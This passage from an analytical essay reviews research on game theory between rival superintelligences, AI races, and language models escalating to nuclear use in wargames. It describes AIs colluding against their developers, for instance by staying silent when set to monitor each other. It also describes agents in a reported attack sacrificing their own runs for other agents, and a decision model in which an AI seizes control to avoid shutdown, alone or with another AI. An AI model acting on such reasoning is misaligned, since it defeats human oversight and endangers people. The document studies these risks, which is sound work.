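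Duclaux and colleagues model programs that see only part of one another. They show that if each player can always change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both race again. In their view, testing a rival's AI from the outside has the same weakness unless the AI can't tell a test from the real situation. (In their own prisoner's dilemma experiments with programs, more transparency led to more cooperation, but they did not prove that it always does.)

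### Making failure less costly

If the two sides can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they might still agree to make it less harmful. Levine describes such a proposal, Oesterheld and Conitzer's "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds without anyone having to predict how the AIs will play.

Take the earlier game of chicken with the harsher crash, where racing together is worth −10, yielding together 3, racing alone 4 and yielding alone 2. When each side chooses at random, both race about once in 169 cases. Now suppose Blue and Red agree to replace real clashes with simulated ones that are worth 1 to each. If the AIs know that a clash is now cheap, each will race half the time. To prevent this, Blue and Red can instruct them to play exactly as they would have if a clash still cost −10:

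| Arrangement | How often both race | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Real clashes | 1 in 169 | 2.92 |
| Simulated clashes, and the AIs adjust | 1 in 4 | 2.50 |
| Simulated clashes, and the AIs play as before | 1 in 169 | 2.99 |

Making clashes less damaging leaves both sides worse off if it leads the AIs to take more risks. If the AIs behave as before, neither side can end up worse off, because the only change is that clashes do less damage. The gain is small here because clashes are rare. If a commitment race had made them happen half the time, each side would gain 5.5 points from the agreement.

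It is only a partial remedy. It doesn't settle who yields, so whichever side wins a commitment race still has the advantage. It also gives each side a reason to cheat. If Red's AI plays as before, Blue could secretly tell its own AI to race every time and get 3.77 on average instead of 2.99. Blue and Red would therefore need a way to verify each other's instructions, which brings back the problem of unreadable code. The loser of a simulated war would also have to accept the result.

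### Would training make them cooperative?

Superintelligences might learn to cooperate through training. In Tobias Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), simple learning programs that would otherwise mostly defect learn to cooperate when an outside planner observes them and gives them extra rewards and punishments. In some games the programs keep cooperating after the planner stops intervening, but in others it has to continue. Rival states have no such planner above them and would have to agree to create one.

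Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt, in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, that current methods will produce cooperative systems. Developers train AI on fixed data and tests, as though the world would not react to it. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt, and the patterns it learned stop holding. The harder it exploits those patterns, the sooner others change their behaviour. In one of their imagined scenes, three reservation systems, each doing what its makers wanted, make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't eat although tables are empty.

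They also cite real cases, such as pricing algorithms that learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. This is good evidence that obedient systems can do harm together. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might predict how its rivals would react. Trivedi and colleagues define their extreme case as an AI that foresees everything except the responses to its own deployment, and it isn't clear that anyone would build a military AI that couldn't foresee those responses.

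Another part of their argument applies at any level of intelligence. They treat cooperation as the process by which a society settles on one of several possible equilibria. Two perfect reasoners in a game of chicken can both see that one of them should yield, but they can't work out which one by reasoning alone. People often settle such questions through custom and law, but two new superintelligences might have no customs or laws in common.

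### Whose bargain would it be?

If each superintelligence is loyal to its own state, the two will have the same conflicts as their states. They might find compromises that diplomats had missed, but if both governments insisted on controlling the same territory, better negotiation would not make those demands compatible.

Loyalty also makes it harder for an AI to commit its side to a deal. Red can trust a promise from Blue's AI only if Blue's government can't switch the AI off, retrain it or overrule it, so tighter human control makes the AI's promises less credible. Governments could make them more credible by giving up some control, perhaps to a jointly built system, but they would then depend on that system being safe. A state that refused to give up control might lose bargains to one that agreed to.

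AIs that are not loyal might reach a deal more easily, because they could leave their makers out of it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The tools that help AIs avoid conflict also make collusion easier. Levine warns that AIs that can read each other might collude against the people they work for in ways people could neither match nor detect.

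Duclaux and colleagues describe a case in which collusion between AIs is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Developers want AIs to check one another, for instance through debate or by reviewing each other's work. Each AI is tempted to report the other, as the developers want, but if the AIs can verify each other's intentions, they can both stay silent. An arms control agreement that used American and Chinese AIs as inspectors would have the same weakness.

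A simple game shows how humanity might lose out because AIs can make deals that hold. Suppose Blue's AI, Red's AI and humanity each hold a third of all power, and any two can defeat the third, losing 10 per cent of everything in the process. If the AIs join forces and share equally, each gets 45 per cent instead of 33. Humanity could offer one of them 50 per cent to change sides, but that AI would have to trust the promise, because it can't inspect people's minds.

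Two AIs could also find a takeover worthwhile together when neither would attempt it alone. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r in every period but faces a 1 per cent chance each time that people will shut it down. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can expect a reward worth about 50r if it cooperates with people and 99r, minus whatever it loses in the takeover, if it seizes control. It therefore seizes control if it would lose less than about 49r. A loss of 60r would deter one AI. If two AIs could split that loss equally and each still earn its full reward afterwards, each would lose 30r and both would go ahead. Saklakov assumes that takeovers always succeed, which makes them look more attractive than they are. He notes that two misaligned AIs might either join forces against people or compete,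 but proves nothing about which is more likely.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence that AIs will work together against their developers' wishes. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others, though this seemed irrational for each agent individually. But these agents all belonged to OpenAI. Systems from rival countries, with different goals and training, may be much less likely to make such sacrifices for each other.

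Goldstein suggests giving each AI a strong national identity, along with some political and legal rights, so that it sides with its own state instead of with other AIs. He also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they struggle to coordinate. Both measures would make collusion less likely, but they could also make war between the AIs more likely, since systems that can't predict or understand each other have trouble making promises. A government may therefore have to choose between reducing the risk that its AI conspires with a rival's AI and reducing the risk that the two fight.

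### Could people join the bargain?

People would do better if they could make deals with the AIs themselves, but Goldstein thinks the commitment problem would be especially severe with such deals because AIs may improve quickly. Some of the most likely compromises would also change the balance of power, since letting an AI improve itself a little would strengthen it and accepting an off-switch would weaken it.

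He also expects that a war would be hard to keep limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. In this trust game, restraint makes sense only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Human enemies have sometimes shown restraint by respecting obvious limits that protect both sides, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect, which would give it less reason to spare anyone else's.

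Two superintelligences would find such limits more easily with each other than with people. Both would depend on data centres and power plants, and could agree not to attack them. Such an agreement might protect some people by accident, since many data centres are in or near cities, but it would not protect farms or hospitals.

To give AIs and people more reason to keep the peace, Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities, granting AIs property and contract rights to encourage trade, and perhaps giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. These ideas depend on both sides having something to lose from war, so he limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. An AI vastly stronger than humanity would risk very little by fighting and would therefore have little reason to bargain.

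## How do people and today's AI systems behave when they play these games?

Most of these models assume that players work out their best choice or copy whoever is doing well. Real players may do neither. Researchers have put people, and more recently language models, into simplified races and crises to see how they behave.

### People in a small AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe an online race they ran between pairs of strangers. Each player acted as a company and, in every round, chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

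Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. A winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

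If players make the same choice in every round, their average earnings in points are:

| What the player does | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays safe, as the rival does | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Plays unsafe alone | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Plays unsafe, as the rival does | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Plays safe alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the 10 per cent cap, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At the higher caps, the race becomes a trust game, in which safe play is better if the rival is likely enough to play safe too. That likelihood must exceed 68 per cent at the 60 per cent cap, but only 3 per cent at the 90 per cent cap.

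Players could also switch from round to round, which makes unsafe play tempting again. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. Even at the 90 per cent cap, that round carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so the player earns 99 points on average instead of 59.

From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both the 60 per cent and 90 per cent caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at the 90 per cent cap. At that cap, a winner who chose unsafe development that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

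Before the race, the researchers measured each player's general attitude to risk by having them pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict who would play unsafe, although the researchers had also expected attitude to risk to matter.

The group with the 10 per cent cap was added later, and its members chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent cap, so the groups differed in more than the cap. In a regression that controls for such differences, the cap has no statistically significant effect.

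This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the equilibrium in the researchers' model changes from unsafe play at the 60 per cent cap to cautious play at the 90 per cent cap. The model fits people's behaviour best when its players respond only weakly to earnings. In that version, a player who finds that another strategy earns 50 points more switches to it 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

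The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would play unsafe. A player who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe had roughly a 65 per cent chance if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the chance rises only to 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

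The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step ahead lowered the chance of unsafe play from 50 to about 43 per cent. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. When both players had just played unsafe, those who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often. A player can get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the rival, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front, which could hide some of the effect of falling behind.

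The experiment is therefore better evidence that cutting corners spreads from one competitor to another than that losing makes people reckless. It says little about a shared disaster, because one player's setback did no harm to the other. (The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, helped fund the work.)

### Experts in an imagined emergency

RAND has asked people with relevant experience to discuss an imagined AI crisis. Rich Girven, who works on these exercises, says RAND ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and each run took two hours. RAND models the discussions on meetings of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the president.

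*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants' recommendations depended on their beliefs about the rewards and risks of AGI. Those who feared falling behind China more than threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who stressed safety would accept a smaller lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

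This is largely the disagreement about whether the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, and the participants had no better numbers than the theorists. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead in AGI would last.

A role-play of this kind can reveal what officials would need to know and which procedures would be too slow. It is much weaker evidence of what a government would do. Participants face no real consequences for a bad decision, and they bring their existing opinions. They also advise only an American president. The scenario sets China's actions, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to their advice. Six runs is also a very small sample. If groups were equally likely to favour racing or restraint, six of them would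 split at least five to one about 22 per cent of the time.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear rivals that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

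In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would really do. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options:

- Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender.
- One was a return to the positions held before the crisis.
- Eleven were forms of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure.
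- Ten were nuclear, from hinting at the use of nuclear weapons to attacking the rival's capital and cities.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for military targets. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule that simulates accidents turned it into all-out war.

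Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. But we can't tell whether nuclear moves made matters worse without also knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder ones.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest choice any of them made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all actions.

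Deadlines seemed to matter a lot, especially for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it acted with restraint for most of the game, and Gemini expected at worst a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign that it called "strictly limited", and the accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war.

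One explanation is that the threat of later punishment deters less near the end of a game. But Payne's scenarios with deadlines also described other dangers, including an imminent attack and the overthrow of the government. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

### How much did the rules encourage escalation?

A state in Payne's game takes territory from its rival whenever it chooses the higher rung, and it wins if it takes enough. This leaves little room for the deals that states should prefer to war under Fearon's theory. War wears down both sides' forces but doesn't shrink the territory that decides who wins, and any concession gives some of that territory to the rival.

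Another rule rewards tactical nuclear use more directly. A threat to destroy the rival's cities counts as much weaker until one side has used a nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule to reflect the idea that actions make threats credible, but it also means that a state must use a nuclear weapon, or wait for its rival to use one, before its gravest threats have their full effect.

The briefings pushed in the same direction. One told both leaders that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Another warned that backing down would look like strategic weakness. Models often argued for acting before it was too late, which Payne also counts as support for theories of preventive war. But in one such case, Claude's stated reason was that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and an argument that repeats the model's instructions is poor evidence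 for a theory of how states behave.

The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and lost all four against other models, while Claude escalated steadily and won all six. A model's training probably also affects how it plays, and the outcome of a crisis may depend on which models are involved.

Some of Payne's broader conclusions have less support. For example, he argues that war can come faster when both sides find each other credible, and cites the game in which Claude played itself, which reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But he also rates both sides as highly credible in the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

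### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on single decisions instead of long games. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times.

In the scenarios about escalation, a model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers recommended one of the two nuclear options, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

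These results look far less alarming than Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing in each turn. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap, up to Payne's 95 per cent, could come from his rules and briefings, how each side reacted to the other, or differences between the models.

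The models also gave different answers when asked the same question again, so an official who asked only once would not see how much the advice varied. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

The country being advised also made a large difference. On average, models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this might be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The difference also suggests that models partly play the character they are given. If so, Payne's results may in part reflect how writers portray Cold War leaders.

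The questions about arms control bear most directly on whether rivals could agree to hold back. GLM refused to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated slightly more often than not. But the models could only choose between cooperating and refusing. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions, as a sensible player in a trust game would.

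### Can instructions reduce escalation?

Concern about warlike language models grew after a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. In the study, five models, now long out of date, each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of that wargame with a small model called Mistral-7B. They tried changing its instructions and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Higher scores mean more escalation:

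| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to nearly zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, the simulated countries took about six nuclear actions across ten simulations when the researchers changed nothing, and none when they asked the model to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a model with little safety training to make the test harder, but ten simulations with one small model, starting from a peaceful situation, are not enough to settle whether such restrictions are premature.

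All eight countries in their experiment got the same instruction, as though every government had agreed to tell its advisers to be careful. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a country that does this alone, which is the main difficulty in a race. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games suggest that a rival might take advantage of such a country. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether countries achieved their other aims.

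Lowering a model's temperature makes it give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is peaceful. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on questions about escalation and recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

Instructions can also increase escalation. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4. Officials who fear losing a race might well describe the situation to an AI adviser in those terms.

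### Would people have made the same choices?

None of these studies gave the same game to people and to language models. According to Jensen and colleagues, an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices.

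Payne instead compares his models with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. He suggests that models lack the fear that held human leaders back, or that they learned from Cold War writers who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also considers that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, and may have lasted only because no crisis has yet given leaders enough reason to break it.

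A simpler explanation is that nobody dies in a simulation, so people who would never order a nuclear strike might use one to win a game, especially if the rules rewarded it. The best test would be to have experienced officials play Payne's game with the same briefings and scoring. If they also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, we would learn more from the models' behaviour about the game than about AI. Even then, a model advising a real government might behave differently, because it would have other instructions, documents and tools.

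### From language models to superintelligences

All three companies whose models Payne tested have since released newer ones. Even accurate results about today's systems would be weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want. Language models learn largely from human writing, so their behaviour in a crisis may reflect how people write about crises. A superintelligence might learn in other ways and have quite different goals.

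Payne's results bear slightly on the hope that AIs which forecast well would avoid war. Claude was the best forecaster of the three. Two-thirds of its predictions were close to what its opponent did, and it showed almost no bias towards expecting too much or too little aggression. Yet it used nuclear weapons within four turns when it played itself, so good forecasting was not enough to produce peace in that game. But the players could not make binding promises or read each other's code, abilities that optimists expect superintelligences to use.

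The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines may matter more. Someone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have called it cautious and might therefore have trusted it in a crisis. Good behaviour in calm conditions would be just as weak a guide to how a more advanced system would act in a crisis.

They are more relevant to governments that consult language models while racing to build something stronger. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model could still influence such a decision through the assessments and options that reach a leader. A model could influence a government's decision about whether to sabotage a rival's AI project in the same way, but none of Payne's seven scenarios involves a race to build AI.
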